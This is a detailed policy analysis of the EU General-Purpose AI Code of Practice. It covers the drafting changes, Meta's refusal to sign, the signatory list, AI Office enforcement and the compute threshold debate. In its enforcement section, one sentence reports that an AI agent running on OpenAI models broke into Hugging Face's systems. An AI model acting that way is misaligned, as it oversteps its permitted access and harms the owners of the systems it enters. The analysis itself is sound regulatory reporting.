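The drafters removed an early warning that the AI Office would have received about new models. Under the third draft, a provider that notified the Office of a top-tier model would have had four weeks to send an assessment of it. The assessment would have covered the model's expected capabilities, the risks the provider had identified, its plans for dealing with them, and any danger during development. If development posed significant risks, the provider would have had to keep updating the assessment.

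Under the final text, the AI Office receives a less specific document at that stage. A provider must have its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across its models, ready within four weeks of the notification. Details of a particular model come later, in its Model Report, which is due when the model goes on the market. The provider can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it first sends an interim version and the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith.

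The evidence of a concession to companies is stronger for this change than for most, because the drafters recorded who had complained. In their notes on the second draft, they wrote that providers "in particular" worried that the assessments would produce too much paperwork for the safety gained. The drafters simplified the process in March and said they expected to streamline it further. The later removal continued a change that began before the US Mission wrote its letter. It also went against the wishes of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had welcomed a mechanism for sharing information before release and wanted it strengthened.

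In the third draft, the drafters dropped a fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models, and companies strongly preferred to reassess a model only after a material change. But the final text requires a new Model Report at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is similarly safe or safer. Most frontier models change often, so the requirement should apply to many of them.

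The July text also requires reports to be more informative in some respects. A provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check whether a headline score reflects what the model did. It must also supply the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user writes anything. In March, providers could describe a model's intended behaviour without including the system prompt.

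Some record-keeping periods got longer and others got shorter. The drafters had raised the period for serious incidents from 12 months to 36 in the third draft after several requests, and they extended it to five years in July. For a model released in January 2026 and retired in January 2029, the third draft would have let the provider discard its safety documentation in January 2030, but required it to keep older versions of its general model documentation until January 2039. The final text requires the provider to keep both for ten years from release, until January 2036. The longer period for safety records got more attention, but the shorter one for general documentation slightly reduces the burden on every provider that has to keep it.

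### What the public can see

The second draft required signatories to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, with sensitive passages removed. In the third draft, the drafters limited this requirement to cases where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and said they did so to align the code with the Act. Freshfields overlooks this condition when it describes the third draft as expecting all signatories to publish summaries.

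The final text kept the condition but narrowed the duty to publish in other ways. A summary of the Framework is now enough, whereas the third draft called for the Framework itself. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but no longer has to give the reasons for releasing the model. Companies can also remove sensitive commercial information without weighing their interests against the benefit to society, which the third draft had required. Providers need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer.

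These changes followed industry's wishes. The US Chamber of Commerce had objected to the publication duties, and the US Mission had asked for stronger protection of trade secrets. There was also a legal reason for caution, since Article 55 does not require publication. That reason supports the condition about necessity better than the July changes. If publication is necessary to reduce a risk, it is less obvious why a company's commercial interests should always prevail.

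Opposition began when the Commission presented the changes, probably at the closing plenary on 3 July. The next day the European Writers' Council and civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen that the public transparency provisions were being deleted, and urged her to restore them. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) summarised a further statement on 7 July, whose signatories described the measures as limited rather than deleted. They argued that making companies' risk management documents public would be fully in line with the Act.

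Members of the European Parliament from several parties then put written questions to the Commission. They objected to "the last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). Bertuzzi's report appeared on 9 July, a day before the code was published.

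The final text still contains a measure on public transparency, so "removal" is too strong a word. The versions between March and July are not public, so it is unclear whether the drafters deleted the measure and then restored part of it, or whether the critics meant that little of it was left. The most important limit, the condition that publication be necessary, had been public since March. But the new exemption and the thinner summaries appeared late, and most participants had no chance to comment on them.

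The text also partly supports the lawmakers' complaint about risk mitigation. In the third draft, a provider had to define in advance at least one level at which each of the four mandatory risks would be unacceptable. In the final text, it has to define at least one level that the model has not yet reached and explain how it will decide what is acceptable. The third draft required "state-of-the-art" safeguards, while the final text requires "appropriate" ones. A recital narrows this difference, since under it appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art. The drafters also added a requirement that safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. In both versions, a provider may release a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

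The Commission does not appear to have answered the questions publicly, and it published the code the next day. Benifei, one of the lawmakers behind the complaint, told Andrews that companies had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for failing to uphold the code. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that Benifei and McNamara later credited the drafters with striking a balance between industry and civil society, including on transparency. Their endorsement made it easier for the Commission to move on, although it did not explain why the late changes were necessary.

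### Information for companies that build on a model

The transparency chapter changed less. A provider must still record all the information listed in the Model Documentation Form, but it can choose whether to use the form. It no longer has to put the information in a document with a prescribed title. It must also give downstream companies the parts of the documentation meant for them.

The main change was to how providers must handle further questions from those companies. The third draft required providers to supply, "in a timely manner", any additional information that a downstream company needed to understand the model and comply with the Act. Under the final text, the company has to ask first, and the information must be relevant to building the model into its product. The provider must reply within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

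For example, a company developing software for hospitals might ask a model's provider how reliably the model reads medical notes in Polish. The provider has two weeks to reply if the company needs the answer to use the model properly and meet its own legal duties. The provider could refuse to disclose a confidential training method that the company does not need to know.

The final text refers explicitly to intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets in this context. This looks like a response to the US Mission and the Chamber of Commerce, which had both called for better protection of secrets, although the third draft already made such disclosures subject to the Act's confidentiality rules. The drafters gave providers some reassurance and a narrower duty to answer, and gave downstream companies a deadline they could enforce in practice by complaining to the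 AI Office. It is uncertain which of these companies, if any, had asked for the deadline.

### Copyright

The drafters of the copyright chapter faced organised pressure from technology companies, which thought the drafts demanded more than the Act did, and from publishers, authors and other rightsholders, who thought they demanded too little. In one of the letters collected in the European Magazine Media Association's *Joint letters*, rightsholders said the third draft had to follow the wording and objectives of the Act and of EU copyright law.

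EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, which includes collecting data to train AI, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not reserved the right. Website owners often make this reservation in robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers (programs that copy pages automatically) which parts of a site to avoid. Both the third draft and the final code require signatories to obey robots.txt. Under the third draft, signatories also had to make "best efforts" to identify and follow other suitable machine-readable reservations, such as metadata attached to an image, whereas the final text requires them to identify and follow these reservations.

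The drafters also changed the rule on piracy websites. In March, they had asked signatories to make reasonable efforts to avoid sites that infringed copyright on a commercial scale and had "no substantial legitimate uses". In the final text, signatories must exclude sites that courts or public authorities in Europe recognise as persistent and repeated infringers, even if they also have legitimate uses. Freshfields concluded that the copyright chapter "significantly raises the bar for compliance".

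Several other duties became firmer too:

- **Infringing output.** The third draft asked for reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising works so closely that it repeatedly produced infringing copies. The final text requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing output, even if it is not repeated.
- **Open-source models.** Their providers, whom the third draft exempted from having to prohibit infringing uses, must now warn users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited.
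- **Complaints.** The third draft let a provider refuse to act on unfounded or excessive complaints. The final text requires it to act diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or it has already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder.

Some details changed in providers' favour. They must follow a new version of robots.txt only if it is technically feasible for both AI companies and rightsholders to implement. Other rights reservations must use a protocol that a standards body has adopted, or one that is technically implementable, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level. A publisher that invents its own signal therefore cannot rely on the code to make companies follow it, but may still have rights under copyright law.

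The clearest loss for rightsholders came when the drafters deleted a measure on third-party datasets. Many developers train on datasets that outside organisations have gathered from the web. The third draft asked signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind such a dataset had respected robots.txt. Lawyers at William Fry argued that deleting the measure meant unlawful material could enter training data undetected, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

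The lawyers were right about the gap, but the deleted duty was weaker than the requirement to verify the source of the data that Digital Watch described. A developer could have met the duty by reading the information on the dataset's website or sending an enquiry, and the draft expressly ruled out any duty to check individual works. The final text also states that copyright law still applies to data collected by third parties. The deletion fits companies' general complaint, made by an Alphabet executive in February, that the copyright rules went too far. It counts as a concession, although the public evidence does not show who asked for this particular deletion.

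Most of the firmer wording cannot be a concession to companies, because it went against what they wanted. According to Andrews, CCIA's Boniface de Champris said in a press release that the safety measures had been streamlined but the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. Rightsholders had pushed for firmer wording and probably had some influence. There was also a good legal reason for the change. Article 53 requires companies to have a policy for complying with copyright law, under which a valid reservation removes the permission to copy. A company that tries to respect a reservation but fails may still be infringing, so a code that asked only for best efforts would have been hard to defend as a way of showing compliance.

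Rightsholders were dissatisfied too. On 30 July a broad coalition of authors, performers, publishers and producers formally rejected the code, along with the Commission's guidelines and its template for summarising training data. In a statement published by European Visual Artists (2025), the coalition called the outcome "not a balanced compromise" and a missed opportunity to protect creators. On the day the code was published, CCIA had said that it still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025).

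## Meta's refusal and the companies that signed

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code, Meta announced that it would not sign. It said the code created legal uncertainty for model developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Google and Microsoft had also complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, but both signed.

### Three stages of refusal

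In a confidential lobbying paper from early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Stieffatre (2025) reports in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* that eight digital lobby groups had already made a similar complaint publicly in early January, telling the Commission that the code would add requirements the Act did not provide for.

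Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, made the company's position public on 4 February at an event that Meta hosted in Brussels. He called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". But he left open the possibility that Meta would sign a later version, saying, "As it stands today, Meta wouldn't sign up to the current draft" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*).

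Kaplan announced Meta's final refusal in a LinkedIn post, which TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* quotes at length. He predicted that over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. To support this, he cited the letter in which European chief executives had asked the Commission to pause implementation of the AI Act.

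That letter was weak support for refusing to sign, because it did not object to any measure in the code. Two of the companies behind it, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, have since signed the code.

### Whether concessions could have won Meta over

Kaplan made his February statement before the third draft and before the US Mission's letter, so neither can have caused it. Meta may still have been undecided at that point, because threatening not to sign is a sensible way to bargain. The Commission responded about a week after Meta and Google criticised the code, when Virkkunen promised at the Paris summit that the code would not create "any extra burden", Corporate Europe Observatory reports.

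Other companies with similar complaints got specific changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl saw confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. They also objected to copyright checks on datasets gathered by others, which they said would "reverse the burden of proof". In their March draft, the drafters took discrimination off the list of mandatory risks and softened the dataset check. They had deleted the check by July.

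Companies therefore asked for both changes, though the published drafts do not show this. The papers do not prove that the requests caused the changes, since the drafters also had a legal argument for a narrower list of risks. But the papers make it much more likely that company pressure was at least part of the cause.

Meta benefited from the same changes, yet Kaplan's main complaint in July was almost the same as in February. This may be because the drafters had not conceded what mattered most to Meta. They kept external evaluation and made most of the copyright rules firmer, including for open-source models. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Meta had its own reasons to worry about copyright because, according to the same investigation, it had trained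 Llama 3 on LibGen, a large collection of pirated books.

It is also possible that Meta's real objection was to European regulation in general. Kroet reports that in January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would work with President Trump to push back against countries trying to rein in social media platforms. In July, Kaplan wrote that businesses and policymakers had "spoken out against this regulation", and the letter he cited was about the Act's timetable. The drafters could not change the Act or its dates.

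A code without external evaluation and with softer copyright rules might have satisfied Meta, but Kaplan never publicly promised to sign one. Such a code would also have further angered the lawmakers and rightsholders who already thought the text too weak. The concessions probably did more to keep the support of companies such as Google and Microsoft than they could have done to persuade Meta.

### The complaint about legal uncertainty

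Meta had a reasonable case on the day it refused. The Commission published its guidelines only that day, and the template for summarising training data and the formal assessment of the code were still to come. Two days before Meta refused, the legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola, who broadly supported the code, warned that some fundamental elements were still missing. He also wrote in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that it was unclear whether companies could sign only some of the chapters.

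Signing doesn't remove all legal risk either. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) points out that a company can follow the copyright chapter and still lose a copyright case, because the courts decide what copyright law requires.

But the missing documents arrived within two weeks, and providers can sign the code at any time, so Meta could have signed in August if those documents had been the obstacle. By not signing, Meta kept the same legal duties but gave up the only method of compliance the Commission had approved in advance.

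Some of the remaining uncertainty also came from companies' requests for a less prescriptive code. The drafters replaced some fixed requirements, such as a named security level, with goals that each provider defines. A provider therefore has more freedom, but must wait to find out whether the AI Office considers its choice good enough.

### Testing the claim of overreach

Kaplan did not name the measures he thought went beyond the Act. External evaluation is a good test of his claim because industry bodies had strongly objected to it and Gil Gasiola also called it controversial. The table compares Article 55 with the code's safety chapter.

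| Subject | Article 55 | Safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of evaluation | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing | State-of-the-art evaluations for each systemic risk |
| Who tests before release | Not specified; a recital mentions internal or independent external testing | The provider and independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
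| Access after release | Not mentioned | Free access for enough independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Treatment of evaluators | Not mentioned | No legal or technical retaliation for good-faith testing |

After a model's release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must give evaluators access to its most advanced versions of the model, including some with minimal safeguards. The provider cannot train its models on the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their consent. In return for protection from retaliation, evaluators must not disrupt the model's availability, mishandle sensitive data, endanger the public or use their findings to coerce the company.

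The best argument for Meta starts with the recital, where lawmakers mentioned internal and external testing as alternatives, whereas the code requires both. Lawmakers also provided for outside scrutiny separately, by giving the Commission the power to request access to a model and evaluate it. The constitutional argument that Benifei and other negotiators made in March also helps Meta, because if a code cannot narrow the Act, it should not be able to extend it either.

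Some legal writers shared Meta's concern. Verfassungsblog, the legal blog that published Gil Gasiola's article, had earlier run a post on the code, titled *When Guidance Becomes Overreach*.

The best argument for the drafters is that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation without explaining what that involves. Repeating the article would have been useless, so the drafters had to describe good practice in more detail than the law does. Independent testing is plausibly part of good practice, since a company about to launch a product has an incentive not to look too hard for problems. The code is also voluntary, so a provider that wants to rely on internal testing can decline to sign the safety chapter and try to show that its own tests are good enough.

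The Commission suggests that providers that do not sign the code explain their compliance through a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the code's. A company that rejected external evaluation may therefore still have to explain why it does not use it. Gil Gasiola saw this influence on non-signatories as an advantage and thought the code could serve as a regulatory benchmark even if some companies refused to sign.

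Meta was right that the code goes further than Article 55 expressly requires. But "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration for testing before release, because Article 55 covers evaluating models for systemic risk and the recital lists external testing as one way to do it. The criticism fits the duties after release better, especially the promise not to retaliate against evaluators. It would be much stronger if the AI Office refused to accept thorough internal testing from a company that had not signed, because external evaluation would then be compulsory in practice, although lawmakers had left the choice open.

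### The companies that signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and other smaller developers. Meta was the most conspicuous absence. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were also missing, as was Apple, although it had been invited to the drafters' workshops for providers.

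OpenAI had already said it would sign when Meta refused, according to Kroet in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Google also signed, although its representative Kent Walker said the code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", as quoted in Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Meta's Kaplan had made almost the same prediction, so fear of slower development does not by itself explain why Meta refused. Google presumably still preferred signing to having to prove its compliance some other way.

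xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore accepted external evaluation but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

It had been unclear whether the Commission would let companies sign only part of the code. In May 2025 an AI Office official told Kroet that this was not yet being considered. Gil Gasiola read the Act as allowing it only for providers without systemic-risk models, who could sign just the transparency and copyright chapters. Gil Gasiola also noted that insisting on the whole code would avoid a patchwork of commitments but could discourage companies from signing a text that was supposed to be voluntary. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the Commission accepted its signature.

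Meta could also have signed only the chapters it disliked least. According to the Commission's questions and answers, a company that opts out of a chapter loses only the code's benefits for that subject. Meta has not signed any chapter, so its objections probably go beyond external evaluation or copyright alone.

### What signing changes

Signing the code changes how a provider shows that it has met its duties under Articles 53 and 55, but not the duties themselves. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. It also promises to trust them more because they are open about their measures. Signatories have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently.

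Signatories can withdraw from the code at any time, and they would need to sign again if it were revised. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years.

A provider that has not signed the code must tell the AI Office what it does instead and explain why that satisfies the Act. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, including after release. The Commission says this is because it knows less about how such a company works and will usually need more detail, for instance about later changes to a model.

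Suppose two companies, only one of which has signed the code, are about to release equally capable models, and neither model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The signatory hires outside evaluators, describes their tests in its Model Report, and can cite the relevant part of the code if officials ask whether it did enough. The other company uses only its own staff. It may still comply with Article 55, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its tests reflect the state of the art and that its staff were free to report bad results. If the Office is not convinced, it can ask for more information or test the model itself.

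Kroet's report of Meta's refusal includes no reply from the Commission or any of the thirteen drafters, and it is unclear whether a drafter ever answered Meta by name. The Commission gives its general answer to companies that refuse to sign in its questions and answers, and Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said much the same later that summer.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

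On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about how they protect their models from theft, monitor them after release and respond to outside safety recommendations. The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It separately sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had either failed to publish the required summary of training data or not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

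The August requests give some support to the worry that the code reaches beyond its signatories. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". On his account, the code is the standard even for companies that stayed out, although legally they have to comply with the Act rather than the code's chapters. But this is one lawyer's reading, and asking a company about external evaluators does not oblige it to hire them.

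In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code, for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In July, an AI agent running on OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same newsletter describes an open letter whose signers urged EU leaders to enforce both the Act and the code fully, and argued that officials need the capacity to check what companies report about themselves.

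That capacity is limited. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Non-signatories are likely to take more staff time because officials must assess each company's own method instead of using the code as a common checklist.

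### Meta's compliance since the refusal

Soares confirmed that Meta had still not signed by the end of July 2026. Meta was not on the September list either. Its Llama models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Its newer Muse models, which first appeared in April 2026, do not get that extra time if Meta offers them in the EU.

In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. It did not say whether it would publish the model's weights. According to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026), Meta's obligations under the AI Act depend on that choice because open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties.

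The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, as Constantin had explained a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, it very likely poses systemic risk, and Meta would have to provide the full documentation and meet the safety duties in Article 55 whether or not it published the weights. The exemption is more useful for smaller models, such as the 30-billion-parameter one that Meta has already opened.

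Little public information exists about how Meta shows its compliance. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the August requests. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. A non-signatory explains its measures to the AI Office rather than to the public, so it is uncertain whether Meta relies on internal testing or uses outside evaluators much as the signatories do.

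## How the drafters defended their text

On 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the code, nine of the thirteen drafters issued a joint statement. They said writing the safety chapter had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but called the result "the best framework of its kind in the world". Most of the statement was about what the Commission still had to do, so their defence depended partly on the Commission's decisions.

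### From opening statements to a public defence

The drafters had opened each earlier version with a statement that mostly asked for criticism. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they presented their text as a foundation to refine. Five weeks later, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they called it "a work-in-progress" and explained that they had had little time since receiving comments. All thirteen signed the March statement, which the European Commission published with the third draft. In it they asked for "constructive criticism" of every part of the text, including the parts they had not changed.

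The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for each subject also wrote two lists of frequently asked questions and an explainer to answer questions that many participants had asked. Alexander Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs, ran an unofficial website that carried these documents and the text of the code. The passage on easy compliance that civil society groups quoted against the drafters in March came from the explainer and was meant to reassure companies. The July statement appeared on the same website but was addressed mainly to the Commission.

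Individual drafters also spoke publicly before the text was final. Bengio praised the process and treated the American letter as helpful advice, and Schaake answered the Act's negotiators. But the confidentiality declaration limits what they can disclose before July 2030 about how they reached particular wording. The joint statement is therefore the best guide to how the safety drafters as a group justified the finished text.

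### Nine signatures out of thirteen

The signatories were the chairs and vice-chairs of the three working groups on systemic risk, including Bengio and Schaake. Oliver and Bommasani, who wrote the transparency chapter, did not sign, and neither did Peukert and Castets-Renard, who wrote the copyright chapter.

The statement concerned one chapter, and the European Commission describes the three chapters as "separately authored", so the statement is not evidence of a split among the drafters. For the same reason, the claim to have written the world's best framework does not cover the copyright rules, which both publishers and technology companies attacked.

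The other four defended their text inside their own chapters. In an introductory note to the final text, published by the AI Office, Oliver and Bommasani explained that a provider hands over the information meant for the authorities only if the AI Office asks for it. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work at that time. These limits address the worry about trade secrets better than the confidentiality rule they had cited in March, because information that stays with the company cannot leak from a government server. They do less to protect secrets that a provider has to share with the companies building on its model.

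Peukert and Castets-Renard wrote in their recitals that the copyright chapter "in no way affects" copyright law, and that signatories remain responsible for checking that their policies comply with the law of each member state. Rightsholders could take this as an assurance that the code had not given away any of their rights.

### Unnamed trade-offs and constraints

The nine safety drafters did not say which trade-offs they had made or which laws had constrained them. That makes it hard to judge what they gave up. They had to remove any measure the Act left no room for, regardless of who had complained, but they could have kept any measure they traded away.

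The condition on publishing safety documents seems to reflect a legal constraint, because Article 55 does not require publication. The exemptions from external evaluation look more like a trade-off between thorough testing and a shortage of qualified testers. Other changes could have either explanation.

The drafters had weakened the promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers, but in their statement they wrote that existing legal protections had limitations and asked the Commission to set up a reporting channel. They evidently still thought the problem was real. They may have concluded that a voluntary code was the wrong place to solve it, or they may have weakened the promise for companies' sake and hoped the Commission would make up for it.

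The phrase "legal constraints" also leaves open which critics the drafters had in mind. The US Mission had argued that the third draft went beyond the Act, while the Act's negotiators had argued that it fell short. The drafters did take a side on the list of risks by repeating their narrow reading of systemic risk. They did not answer the legal objection to mandatory external evaluation.

The drafters said almost nothing about procedure. They said the chapter came from several rounds of drafting with feedback from "providers, civil society, and independent experts", as though the three groups had taken part on equal terms. They did not respond to the complaint that leading companies had seen revised text while others had not, or to the lawmakers' objection to late cuts in public transparency. The complaint about access was largely for the Commission to answer, since the AI Office ran the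 process, but the drafters could have answered the objection to the cuts, which were in their own text.

### Five to fifteen providers

Companies complained most often that the code was too burdensome. The drafters' main answer was that the burden would fall on very few companies. They wrote that they had drafted the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties on systemic risk. They named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind.

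In March the drafters assumed only "a small number" of providers and said that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm this. By July they gave a range and stressed that they had stated the assumption "clearly and repeatedly", in public and directly to the Office. They seem to have wanted the assumption on record in case the Commission did not act on it.

The assumption is a sensible basis for a demanding text. A company that can pay to train one of the world's most advanced models can also pay outside experts to test it for a month. The same requirement could delay a small company's product by several months. The argument is a good response to the fear that the code would crush European startups, but a weak one to Google or Microsoft, which any plausible threshold would cover. Those companies had complained that particular duties were excessive or had no basis in the Act, and that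 complaint does not depend on how many other companies have the same duties.

The drafters could not make the assumption hold because the Act's standard for "high-impact capabilities" rises whenever the frontier advances, while the threshold for presuming that a model meets it stays at 10^25 FLOP. They accepted that this figure may have been appropriate when the Act passed and the threshold applied to a handful of models, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

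One company can release many models, so forecasts of hundreds of models don't directly refute the figure of 5 to 15 providers. But training at a given scale gets cheaper over time, so the number of companies above a fixed threshold seems unlikely to stay that low for long.

If a European startup trains its first large model in 2027 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP while the leading developers use 10^27, its model will have had 3 percent of the computation of the largest models and will not match them. The law will still presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, because its training computation is three times the threshold. Unless the startup rebuts the presumption, it will need a safety framework, evaluations of each systemic risk, outside evaluators and a report to the AI Office.

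The drafters built some relief into the chapter, but it would help this company only a little:

- **Smaller companies.** They may put less detail in their Model Reports and can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. They still have to do most of the work.
- **Similarly safe or safer models.** A provider has to know the reference model well. The code assumes this for the provider's own models, and for other companies' models if the provider has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A newcomer has no earlier model of its own, and downloading an open one provides the parameters but not necessarily the rest.

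The startup will thus find it harder to obtain the exemption that established companies can use for successive releases. A higher threshold would help it much more. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the chairs had publicly suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At that level, the law would not presume that the startup's model posed a systemic risk.

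Raising the threshold for training computation could exclude models that are still dangerous. The Commission can designate such models individually, but only after it notices them.

### What the Commission decided about the threshold

The drafters said the Commission could raise the threshold, add thresholds based on capabilities or other factors, give providers a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption, and declare that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

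Eight days later the Commission provided part of this. The Act already let companies contest the classification, and the Commission's guidelines say companies must base their arguments on their model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Whether the procedure is rapid and reliable depends on how the AI Office handles cases.

The Commission has been slower on the threshold itself. Article 51 of the Act says the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but leaves it to judge when that is. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which are the natural place for a test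 based on capabilities.

By April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. The Commission had good reasons to hesitate, since a threshold that moves every year makes it harder for companies to plan for the rules that will apply to them. But its delay undermined the drafters' argument that the chapter could be demanding because it would cover few companies. The Commission had adopted the chapter without ensuring that the number would be small.

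### The other demands

The rest of the statement dealt mostly with things the code could not settle, because a code sets out what its signatories will do and cannot oblige the Commission to hire people, create a unit or revise a law. The drafters had tried to use the code's text to address such matters in March, when they attached an appendix of recommendations for the AI Office on reviewing the code. In July they put such recommendations in the statement instead.

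| Demand in July 2025 | Could the code have settled it? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reviews, such as every two years | No | The AI Office plans a review at least every two years |
| Continuing guidance on compliance | No | A report on one of the ten safety commitments appeared in October |
| A whistleblower channel at the AI Office | No, though it could have kept the promise against retaliation | Open since November 2025 |
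| 100 staff in the AI safety unit | No | 36 to 38 in July |
| A technical foresight unit | No | Unclear |
| More international engagement | No | The EU backs a proposed body to monitor AI safety |

#### Updates and guidance

The drafters wanted the Commission to present a mechanism for updating the code on the day it published the code. They suggested a review about every two years, less thorough than the original drafting, with independent experts among those consulted. The AI Office plans reviews at a similar interval.

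They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. This is hard to reconcile with a voluntary code, because signatories have to sign again when the text changes and the Commission cannot make them do so. Guidance is more flexible because signatories have already agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with it.

In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the analysis, the measure that defines these four roles most needed clarification. The analysis compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist. The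 drafters had asked for this kind of help, but it came 15 months after the code and nearly three months after the Commission could start imposing fines.

#### Whistleblowers

The Commission met this demand most fully. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) dates the tool's launch to the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it to report suspected breaches in any official EU language, and they can stay anonymous, as the drafters had wanted.

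The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation only since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). For about eight months before that, workers who used the Commission's reporting tool lacked this protection and relied mainly on anonymity. The drafters had also asked for the rights that national reporting channels give, such as deadlines for a reply and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets, but it is less clear whether the tool provides these.

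Mätzler notes that the AI Office also opened a complaint tool and a separate channel for companies that build on others' models, neither of which was part of the request.

#### Staff and foresight

The drafters endorsed other experts' proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They cared as much about who the Commission hired as about how many. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it approached leading researchers directly, travelled to California to meet them, paid well above normal government rates and hired quickly. It had recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without having any regulation to enforce.

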